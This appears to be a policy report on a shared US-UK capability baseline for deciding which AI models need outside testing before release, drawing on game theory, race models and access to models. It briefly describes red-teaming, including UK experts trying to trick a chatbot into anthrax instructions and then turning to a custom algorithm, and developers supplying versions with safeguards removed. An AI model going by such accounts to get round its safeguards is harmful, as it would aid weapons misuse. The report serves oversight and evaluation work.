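# A shared government baseline of AI capabilities, and its use in deciding which systems must be tested before release

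## What a capability baseline is, and who tests AI models for governments

To decide whether a new AI model needs special treatment before its release, a government must know how that model compares with the ones people can already use. (A model here is the trained software behind a chatbot or an automated agent.) Suppose a new American model can find and exploit security flaws in common software. Delaying its release protects very little if a Chinese model that anyone can download can do this equally well, but the ability is a reason for caution if no other available model comes close. Officials cannot find out which is the case by testing only the new model.

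A capability baseline is a regularly updated measurement of what the leading AI models of several countries can do, made on comparable tests. The proposal is for governments to share this baseline and use it to decide which new models outside experts must test before public release. No government has adopted the whole scheme, but parts of it exist. American and British agencies test leading models, some before release, and American officials have assessed Chinese models.

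*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, treats tracking domestic developers and tracking other countries' progress as one job, because officials who watch only their own companies cannot judge worldwide risk. The paper also acknowledges that benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks used to score models, often fail to capture important abilities. A baseline built from benchmarks will therefore often miss those abilities too.

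### Measuring, selecting and acting

Discussions of AI testing often confuse three questions: what models can do, which models must be tested, and what should follow from the result. Suppose the best freely available model completes 40 of 100 tasks in a test of hacking skill. People who disagree about policy can still agree on that measurement. A government might then require outside testing for any new model likely to complete more than 60 tasks, which would add cost and delay for the developers of those models. If testers found that a new model completed 75, the government could let the developer sell it freely, limit it to vetted customers or hold it back. That choice depends on how much danger officials will accept for how much benefit. Someone could trust the original score of 40, think the threshold of 60 is too low, and be undecided about what to do with the model that scored 75.

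Officials applying the rule have to choose which models to test before knowing how capable the models are, so they must rely either on a proxy for capability, such as the computing power used in training, or on a quick preliminary test.

Most proposals cover only frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Laws and institutes define the term differently. This report also distinguishes open-weight models from closed ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers produced by training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model. People can use a closed model only through its developer or a licensed host, who can monitor for abuse and cut off customers' access.

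Testers run both capability tests and safeguard tests. A capability test measures what a model can do when testers draw out its best performance, or when someone has removed its tendency to refuse. A safeguard test measures how well the protections around a model keep people from using a dangerous ability. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, describes a safeguard test in which four experts at the British government's institute tried to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for an anthrax weapon. When it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. Getting an answer would show that the safeguard was weak. Whether that answer would help a real attacker is a question of capability, which a specialist has to judge.

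Both results matter when deciding whether to release a closed model, because the developer can add filters or restrict access. The safeguard result matters much less for an open-weight model. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) points out that outsiders can fairly easily fine-tune such a model, which means training it further on data they choose, including data that serves misuse. A baseline that covers both kinds of model therefore has to record capabilities first.

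### From monitoring the field to testing models

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, proposed that governments measure AI systematically, as they already measure inflation and road traffic. Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They complained that officials mostly learned about AI by convening experts, which was slow and haphazard, and that facial recognition and deepfakes had caught governments unprepared after well over a decade of visible research. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about a question, and monitoring as repeating the measurement to detect changes, so a capability baseline is, in their terms, a monitoring scheme.

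They wanted governments to measure much more than a baseline. Governments would assess how products already on sale behave, including their bias, robustness and possible harmful uses. The precedent was a 2019 study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency, which evaluated more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant differences in performance between demographic groups. Governments would also follow research progress by counting publications and tracking scores on public benchmarks such as ImageNet, a test of image recognition. They would track computing power, data and funding too, because a jump in these inputs may signal progress before benchmark scores change. In fields that matter for security, officials would monitor particular abilities. A burst of research on AI for cyberattack, for instance,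 might prompt more spending on defence.

Whittlestone and Clark gave governments the central role. Officials would set the objectives and keep the core datasets and search tools in public hands, but could contract out some of the technical work to universities and companies. Doing the core work in-house would let governments tailor the results to policy and train public servants to understand the technology. Whittlestone and Clark thought a likely failure was that a government would fund a measurement body that never quite connected with decision-makers. To avoid this, they proposed starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a need that some part of government already had.

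Their intended uses included checking whether products comply with regulation, ranking products publicly to reward the better ones, directing research money and giving early warning. They also wanted to compare countries, chiefly as research ecosystems, so that policymakers could see where their own was strong or weak. They did not describe a common test for American and Chinese models. In a footnote, they ruled out privileged access to companies' systems, so governments would examine only what an ordinary customer could buy and could not test a model before its release. Later proposals differ on this point. *The Closing Window*, five years later, calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles.

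Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did nothing, the gap in knowledge between them and industry would widen until some release surprised policymakers into hurried lawmaking. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, describes something close to that surprise in spring 2026, though not the lawmaking. By its account, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were markedly better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks autonomously. The White House hastily assembled a task force, and the agency that defends American critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. IFP was arguing for a bigger testing budget, so it had reason to emphasize the disorder.

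In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (July 2023) examined the monitoring of AI and included a chapter on foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies adapt to many uses. By March 2024, Anthropic was arguing for outside tests of individual models. The company already had a policy of testing its own systems and releasing only those that passed, but it called this insufficient because it depended on decisions by single private firms.

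Anthropic proposed testing in two stages. Developers would first run fast, automated tests for a wide range of risks, tuned to favor false alarms over missed dangers. A model that set off an alarm would then get a slower, more thorough examination, probably with human experts trying to elicit the worrying ability. This partly solves the problem of choosing models before testing them, because the automated results determine which models are examined closely. But it also means that developers screen their own models, and if they run the first stage carelessly or in their own interest, a dangerous model might never reach the experts. Anthropic said trusted third parties should therefore audit how companies run their tests.

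Private firms could run tests that the law requires, much as accountants audit company books, and universities could run their own programmes. Governments would run a small number of mandatory tests themselves, especially on national security, where the relevant knowledge is often classified. The regime would cover only the largest systems, a small minority. Anthropic also suggested that countries experiment with mutual recognition, under which one government accepts another's test results. It warned that tests that are easy to run but measure safety badly achieve nothing, while accurate tests that are hard to run favour rich companies. Anthropic is itself a rich company, and it admitted that it was not impartial on open-weight models because it mainly sells closed ones.

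In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another US Commerce Department agency, conducted a separate inquiry into open-weight models. NTIA's *Recommendations* said the evidence did not yet justify restricting the publication of weights and asked the government to monitor the field instead. Officials would collect evidence on capabilities and risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act when a threshold was crossed. The agency separately recommended criteria for which models should be tested before developers publish their weights.

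NTIA's most useful idea for a baseline is the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model reaching the same one. A government that wants to restrict a capability has to act within that interval, because the capability may be impossible to remove once it is in published weights. Closed models thus preview what everyone will later be able to download, which is partly why NTIA wanted them audited. NTIA also explained why counting a model's parameters (its weights) is a poor substitute for testing it. An American executive order had defined the models of concern partly by size, at tens of billions of parameters. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about 8 billion, fell below that threshold but beat the company's older Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks.

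### The American and British institutes

By then both governments had bodies that could do some of this work. The American one began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the government set up within NIST after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shifted its mandate towards national security and foreign AI, and it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By the end of September 2026 its name had changed again to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which includes President Trump's preferred term for AI. Most writing about the office still uses CAISI.

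NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out CAISI's tasks. The closest to a baseline is assessing the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems and the state of international competition. CAISI also leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical weapons, and looks for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models. A Frontier Assessment team compares American and foreign models and works with companies on testing before release, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. CAISI must also guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and help secure US dominance of international standards, tasks that are harder to reconcile with a shared international scheme.

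The British government also founded its institute in 2023, as the AI Safety Institute, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025. *UK AI Security Institute established*, from the defence and aerospace trade association ADS, reports that the renamed institute has a narrower remit, covering the most serious security risks but not bias or freedom of speech. UK AISI is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release, informs British and allied policymakers, and researches ways to reduce the risks. Its *About* page lists research on how far AI can assist cyberattacks separately from research on how well safeguards prevent misuse.

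The institutes differ greatly in size. The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100, and in October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A separate $10 million loan, spread over two years, brought its funds to about $15 million. Published comparisons disagree, probably because some leave out the loan. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, counts only the $10 million and puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July, counts the loan and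 reports that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

More money for CAISI has support in Washington, but the figures vary widely. The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 asks for $27 million. IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration has assigned it. A House bill, H.R. 9363, would write the center into law with $20 million a year. But its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said at a House hearing in July that the real need is closer to $100 million, FedScoop reported.

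CAISI and UK AISI differ in leadership as well as money. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director within days of the appointment. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that CAISI's findings could now be softened to suit the industry, while others think that closeness to the president might bring it influence and funds. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell lead UK AISI as directors, and wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) in that capacity.

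CAISI also says little in public now. Transformer reported that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing model assessments in June 2026, although NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16. NIST still publishes guidance, and is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI improves what people can do. The missing assessments matter more than the guidance for a baseline that several governments are meant to trust.

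Neither institute can compel a developer to submit a model. NIST says companies work with CAISI "on a voluntary basis", under agreements such as those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI reported in CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). UK AISI also has no direct regulatory powers, though Transformer judges that it has more influence within its own government than CAISI has. CAISI can examine a Chinese open-weight model more freely than an unreleased American one, because anyone can download published weights without the developer's permission. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (November 2026) reports that a bill before the House would make pre-release review compulsory for the most powerful models, but developers would have to give access to the National Security Agency, not CAISI.

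## Why it matters that governments know the same facts, and know that others know them

A government could measure every leading model, keep the results secret, and act on them alone. The case for sharing a baseline depends on the claim that holding a model back for testing makes more sense when rivals do the same. Each government then has to predict what the others will do, and therefore what they know.

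Philosophers and economists distinguish three ways a fact can be known within a group. It is private knowledge if only some members know it, and mutual knowledge if every member does. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Two governments might each discover in secret that the same model can break into power-grid software. They would then have mutual knowledge of the danger but not common knowledge, because neither would know that the other had found it.

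The philosopher David Lewis gave an early and influential account of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969), a book about how people coordinate, for example on which side of the road to drive on. In his account, people have common knowledge of a fact when a shared state of affairs gives each of them reason to believe it, and reason to believe that the others have the same reason. They don't have to think through an endless chain of "I know that you know", which nobody could do. If a waiter drops a tray in front of two diners, each can see the broken plates and see the other looking at them.

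The economist Robert Aumann defined common knowledge mathematically in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). His definition uses a list of possible states of the world. The list starts with the true state, followed by every state that one person cannot rule out, then every state that the other person could not rule out in any of those, and so on until there are none left to add. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state on the list. Aumann proved that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their current estimates of an event are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, even if their evidence differs. So if two governments openly and persistently disagree about how dangerous a model is, they started from different assumptions, doubt each other's word, or are reasoning badly.

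### Two governments deciding whether to test

Suppose governments A and B each have a dangerous new model ready. Each can test its model first or rush it out. The table gives their payoffs on an arbitrary scale, with A's first.

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A rushes** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A should do whatever it expects B to do. If B tests, testing gives A 4 rather than 3, and if B rushes, rushing gives A 2 rather than 0. Both governments prefer that both test, but both rushing is also stable, because neither gains by changing alone.

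Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B will test. Testing is then worth 4p to A, and rushing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. A does at least as well by testing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p ≥ 2/3. At p = 1/2, A does better by rushing, which is worth 2.5, than by testing, which is worth 2.

Now suppose that neither government is sure the models are dangerous. If the models are harmless, testing wastes time and each government does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Both initially think the models are probably harmless, and would rush if they learned nothing more. A then runs a secret test and finds that the models are dangerous. If A thinks there is an even chance that B ran a similar test, it can put the chance that B will test before release at no more than 1/2, so A rushes. If B did run a similar test and reasoned the same way about A, both governments rush even though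 both know the models are dangerous and would prefer that both test.

Being surer of what the other side knows may not help. Government A might be 90% sure that government B has discovered the danger, but also think that B believes A is unaware of it. A should then expect B to rush, and should rush too.

A published measurement can change this. If a body that both governments trust posts the result where both will read it, each knows that both have seen it, and that the other knows this too. B might still rush, because both rushing remains a stable outcome even when both know the facts. But A no longer has to worry that B doesn't know the danger, or that B thinks A doesn't. It only has to judge how likely B is to test. If A puts the chance at 80%, testing is worth 3.2 to A and rushing 2.8.

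A could instead send B the result privately and ask for a receipt. Ariel Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) shows how this can fail, even when messages rarely get lost. In a version with the payoffs above, A's computer sends a message only if the test finds danger. B's computer automatically acknowledges it, A's computer acknowledges that reply, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost.

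If B receives nothing, it thinks the models are probably harmless and rushes. Suppose A has sent its message and heard nothing back. Either the message was lost, which has a probability of 1%, or it arrived and the reply was lost, which has a probability of 0.99%. B is therefore more likely than not (50.3%) to have received nothing and to rush, so A rushes too. Now suppose B received the message but got no answer to its acknowledgement. By the same arithmetic, A more likely than not heard nothing back and will rush, so B rushes. The argument repeats for any number of messages. After twenty of them, both governments know of the danger, each knows that the other knows, and so on through many levels, but the only equilibrium is still for both to rush.

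Rubinstein called the example paradoxical, because intuition suggests that real people would coordinate after enough messages. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet offered a more practical standard in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, also from 1989. It can be enough that everyone believes the fact with probability at least p, believes with probability at least p that everyone else does, and so on. With the payoffs above, p would have to be at least 2/3. A report that almost everyone concerned reads can meet this standard, but the exchange of messages can't, however many are sent, because whoever sent the last one thinks the chance that it arrived is only about half.

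The example is simplified, and its result depends on the numbers chosen. If rushing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, each government would do better by rushing whatever the other did, so publication would not change their choices. Real governments also choose repeatedly, watch each other and can make agreements, all of which can make restraint easier. Their agencies and companies have their own aims. The example also assumes that the measurement is accurate and that both governments trust it. If B thinks the published result is A's propaganda, they have no shared fact to act on.

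### Developers, agencies and rival states

The main problem between developers and governments is that developers know things governments don't. IFP says in its paper on CAISI's budget that competition leads companies to keep much of what they know secret, and that what becomes public circulates mostly among experts. Briefings for policymakers are infrequent and "sanitized". No one has the staff to answer some questions, such as whether AI systems already running on the government's classified networks have exploitable weaknesses.

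Officials also need outside measurements because a developer's own results can differ from independent ones. A later IFP report on the automation of AI research compares two measurements of recent progress. Anthropic's benchmarking suggests that its Mythos models began a faster trend in capability growth. As of August 2026, independent benchmarking by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent speedup. An official who saw only one of these results could badly misjudge how much time there was to prepare.

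A confidential briefing can tell a government what one company knows. Rival developers need something more public, because each may be willing to slow down only if it believes that the others will. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes that frontier companies give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. He calls this the key step in making any commitment to slow down verifiable, and has committed Anthropic to it whether or not others follow. Competitors without access to Anthropic could then rely on what the evaluators report.

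Inside a government, some agencies may know much more than others. According to IFP, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve were already calling bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting while the agency that defends critical infrastructure was still waiting for access to Mythos. Even agencies with the same information may each assume that another is handling the problem, which is one reason to settle their roles in advance, as IFP recommends. IFP's proposed budget for CAISI includes $10.2 million for distributing findings, working on international standards and coordinating with industry, compared with $13.7 million for monitoring the field and running evaluations. The work would include helping to set up a centre to which banks and utilities report AI-enabled attacks. The centre would alert all its members, so each would know the others had received the same warning.

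Rival states already agree that the United States is ahead in AI. In a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was "trailing substantially". Justin Lin, who headed Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. That agreement does not cover how dangerous the models are or what either government would do about the danger.

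Distrust makes shared facts harder to establish. Within days of Amodei's proposal in September to slow down AI, President Trump said it helped China, and Chinese state media called it an American strategy of containment (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Beijing might well view a capability score from CAISI with the same suspicion.

The United States and China have some means of notifying each other after an AI safety incident, though Sinica's *The Fever Broken — for Now* jokes that it may amount to Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng swapping mobile numbers. A phone call is useful in an emergency, but it leaves out most of the officials and companies whose behaviour the other side has to predict. IFP wants the United States to use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of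 verifying compliance.

### When knowing a rival's position adds danger

Publishing comparable scores could also make governments more reckless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

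A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill usually decides the race when μ is large, but a team can gain a lot by cutting corners when μ is small.

If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can afford to be careful and weak ones take risks. A reckless team then wins only if every team is weak. If all capabilities are public, the leader looks at its distance from the runner-up instead. Two strong teams that would each have been careful in ignorance discover that they are close, and both cut corners. For two teams, the formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

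| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The abstract concludes that the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own, the greater the danger. But in the main text, Armstrong and his co-authors acknowledge the exception in the lower row, that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is lower and corner-cutting matters more. Complete ignorance is safest in both rows, but it is hardly a policy option, since developers test their own models.

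In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the outcome. Two states compete, and a number m, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead in performance (capability minus safety) improves the odds of winning. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

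Public information leads states to compete less when it shows they are far apart, but to sacrifice safety to win when it shows they are close. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with high enmity (0.9) and μ at 1.44, public information is the more dangerous kind when m is above 6 and the safer kind when m is below 6. Luck matters more at lower values of m, and when it matters a great deal, cutting corners improves a state's odds of winning too little to justify the risk.

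The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built faster in response. By the time it learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles, it had 40 of its own, and by 1965 it had more than a thousand. Openness can be dangerous too, as Sputnik illustrates. President Eisenhower had not treated speed as a priority in the American satellite programme until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States launched its own satellite four months later.

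These cases show that both effects are plausible, but they are weak tests of the model. The missile buildup was partly a race to have more missiles, whereas the model is about a race to be first with a new technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues also concede that the space race was probably less dangerous than many other technology races.

People disagree about whether the AI race is decisive. Developers replace their models every few months, so a lead in any one release is temporary, which suggests the race is not very decisive. But if AI systems increasingly build their successors, a small lead could grow into a permanent one. Some American leaders talk as if the race were decisive. Trump, for example, has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). If leaders on both sides believe the race is decisive, and published scores show that the two sides are nearly level, the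 warning from Armstrong and colleagues applies.

A wide gap can also be dangerous. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader uses a risky technology only if it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, summarizing a 2021 version of this work, report that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. Widening the American lead could therefore make a very hostile laggard more reckless.

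The race models omit two benefits that a baseline might bring, because they assume that competitors cannot make agreements and that they know from the start how their safety choices affect the chance of disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information plays a different role when competitors can make agreements, because each can make its restraint depend on the other's. Real governments also don't know in advance how their safety choices affect the risk, so a test showing that an AI system can run a cyberattack teaches them about danger as well as about who is ahead.

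That second kind of lesson may matter more for cooperation. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, describes a newer model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its scenarios, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the article, the sprint ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, but restricting its supply of chips does not end it. Governments might therefore gain more by publishing what models can do than by publishing a precise ranking, though comparable test scores make it hard to do the first without revealing the second.

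### How large a lead is enough

Amodei wants companies to slow the growth of capabilities, not stop it, so that safety work can keep up. But in the same essay, Amodei says democracies can slow down only by the amount of American companies' lead, because Chinese projects that had not slowed would otherwise pull ahead. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology and policy, Amodei called the argument that China would "jump ahead" if American laws slowed the industry "absolutely correct".

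A lead of this kind provides little time. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones. If American companies worked at half speed for a year while Chinese companies kept their current pace, the Americans would lose six months of their lead, which is nearly all of it. Amodei hopes that slowing down could add a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. Under his own rule, most of that time would have to come from an agreement with China or from a larger lead.

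The rule also assumes that Chinese companies would keep their pace if American ones slowed. ChinaTalk argues that they would slow too, because they learn from American models and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. It estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might barely change. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. It argues that the real American advantage is about nine times as much computing power, which a few months' delay would not remove. If either argument is right, the United States can slow by more than its measured lead.

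Officials can also agree on the lead and draw opposite conclusions. Amodei sees it as time the United States can use for safety. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, estimated the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, argued in ChinaTalk in December 2026 that no measured lead has ever felt large enough. People in Washington told Qian that the United States should get further ahead so that it could comfortably slow down. When Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Evaluations had put Chinese models behind throughout the previous year, but American commentators kept saying that China was catching up or might win.

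According to Qian, people who fear losing look for other evidence when the capability scores don't justify the fear. For example, they point to China's electricity supply, which is about twice America's. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and that electricity cannot make up for a shortage of advanced chips. They also point to prominent researchers who have returned to China. But 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian concludes that the problem is more psychological than technical, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulation.

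A published measurement changes what a government believes about its rival, but it may not change how much the government fears being left behind. Suppose that, in the coordination game, A expects to lose 10 points, instead of scoring 0, if it tests alone. It will then test only if it is at least 92% sure that B will too, up from 67%. Evidence that would have persuaded A before is no longer enough, although nothing about B has changed.

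The reaction to Kimi K3, a Chinese model, supports Qian. On ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, Aqib Zakaria said the release had left everyone in the American AI community "a little bit afraid", after months in which the United States had been pulling further ahead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* attributes the alarm less to psychology than to technology companies, which have promoted the idea of a race in order to win government contracts and weaken regulation. A company with that motive would keep promoting the race even if AI capabilities were measured better.

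Qian's argument is weaker if it means that all such fear is irrational. Benchmarks miss things, and a government could have a secret programme that nobody outside has tested. Several of Qian's replies, such as the one about chips, are factual claims that officials could check. Better measurement could settle some of these disputes, but not how large a lead a government should want. Governments could decide that in advance, for example by agreeing that a six-month lead on a named set of tests is enough to allow three months of testing for each new model. A single impressive Chinese release would then change the policy only if it changed the measured lead.

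## Obtaining the models and drawing out what they can do

To measure a lead on a named set of tests, officials need access to models from both countries, and testers who can get each model to perform at its best. How much access officials get depends on who developed the model and whether they have released it.

### Getting hold of the models

CAISI gets access to unreleased American models through agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after release. In return it would suggest safety improvements, which it planned to work on with its British counterpart, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*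 (2024). The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding, according to Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024).

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes these five as all the major American developers. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers not only give early access but frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and testing can take place in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which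 CAISI convenes. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

NIST's announcement includes no deadline for handing over a model, no minimum testing time and no penalty for a company that stops cooperating. The White House finalized a broader voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A foreign government that is supposed to rely on an American result therefore can't check how long the testers had or what they agreed to leave out.

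Developers also keep improving a model after testers have seen it. UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview before its release and later received a newer checkpoint (a version saved after further training). UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks used to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. It solved one of the ranges, which no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts. A government that had tested only the first version would have recorded a score for Mythos Preview that was too low for the newer one.

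Testing a Chinese open-weight model works differently, as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains. The testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's online service, so Z.ai could not read the test questions or alter the answers. They used a compressed version of the weights, with each number stored in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own customers. They also followed Z.ai's recommended settings, such as how much text the model can take in at once and how long it may reason. On mathematics tests, they used a prompt from Z.ai that specifies the answer format. Scores were 5–10% lower without it.

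CAISI then reran two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, one in graduate-level science and one in competition mathematics, and got matching results. A much lower score would have suggested a wrong setting or damage from the compression. The match is good evidence that the set-up was right for short questions with definite answers, but weaker evidence for tasks that take the model hundreds of steps, because neither test includes such tasks.

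Anyone with enough hardware can repeat such a test, which is an advantage for a baseline that several governments have to trust. UK AISI also tested GLM-5.2, as did the private company Irregular in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. But the models need a lot of hardware. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, which take up about 750 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Holding them in memory would take six Nvidia H200 chips, one of the types CAISI used. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need at least 20 at the same precision.

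Kimi K3 was also a foreign closed model for a few days. Its developer, Moonshot AI, launched it on 16 July 2026 and promised the full weights by 27 July, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). UK AISI planned to test it only once the weights were out. A tester can use a developer's online service, but has to send the developer the questions and can't be sure which version of the model produced a reply or whether hidden filters changed it. CAISI warns that scores obtained through Chinese companies' services may differ from its own, especially on safeguards. A foreign developer can also choose to cooperate. For the UK, Mythos Preview is a foreign closed model, and UK AISI tested it before its release.

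Companies never release some of the models they build. CAISI has tested unreleased American models, but only those that developers submitted, and it may not know what others exist. It has no comparable way to examine unreleased Chinese models, so officials can only infer what those models can do from research papers, chip supplies, former employees and intelligence.

| Type of model | How testers get access | What they can learn | What they can't learn |
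|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic, before release | The developer agrees | Ability with safeguards reduced, including in classified tests | How much the developer improves it afterwards |
| Foreign, open-weight | Download | Ability under settings the tester controls, which others can check | What the developer's private tools would add |
| Foreign, closed | A customer account, or the developer agrees | At least what a customer can do with it | With only a customer account, the exact version and its ability without filters |
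| Domestic, internal use only | The developer agrees | Whatever the developer allows | Whether the company has a stronger model |
| Foreign, internal use only | None | Indirect clues | Almost everything else |

A baseline built this way mostly covers models that developers have released or are about to release. Officials can use it to judge what an attacker could obtain today, but it is a poor guide to how far a rival's best laboratory has progressed.

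### Why a score is a lower bound

A model that breaks into a test computer has shown that it can, but one that fails may still have the ability if the testers gave it too little time, poor tools or a badly worded request. Testers call the work of ruling out these other explanations "elicitation". Because they may not rule them all out, a score is usually a lower bound on what the model can do. It can be too high, though, if the training data included the answers or the model got lucky in a small number of attempts.

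The budget, which testers usually measure in tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), makes a large difference to how well a model performs. Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, studied hacking ability using 291 tasks, and ten security professionals helped calibrate its estimates of how long each task takes a human expert. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes its finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. That result used 2 million tokens per task. With 10 million, the figure rose to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

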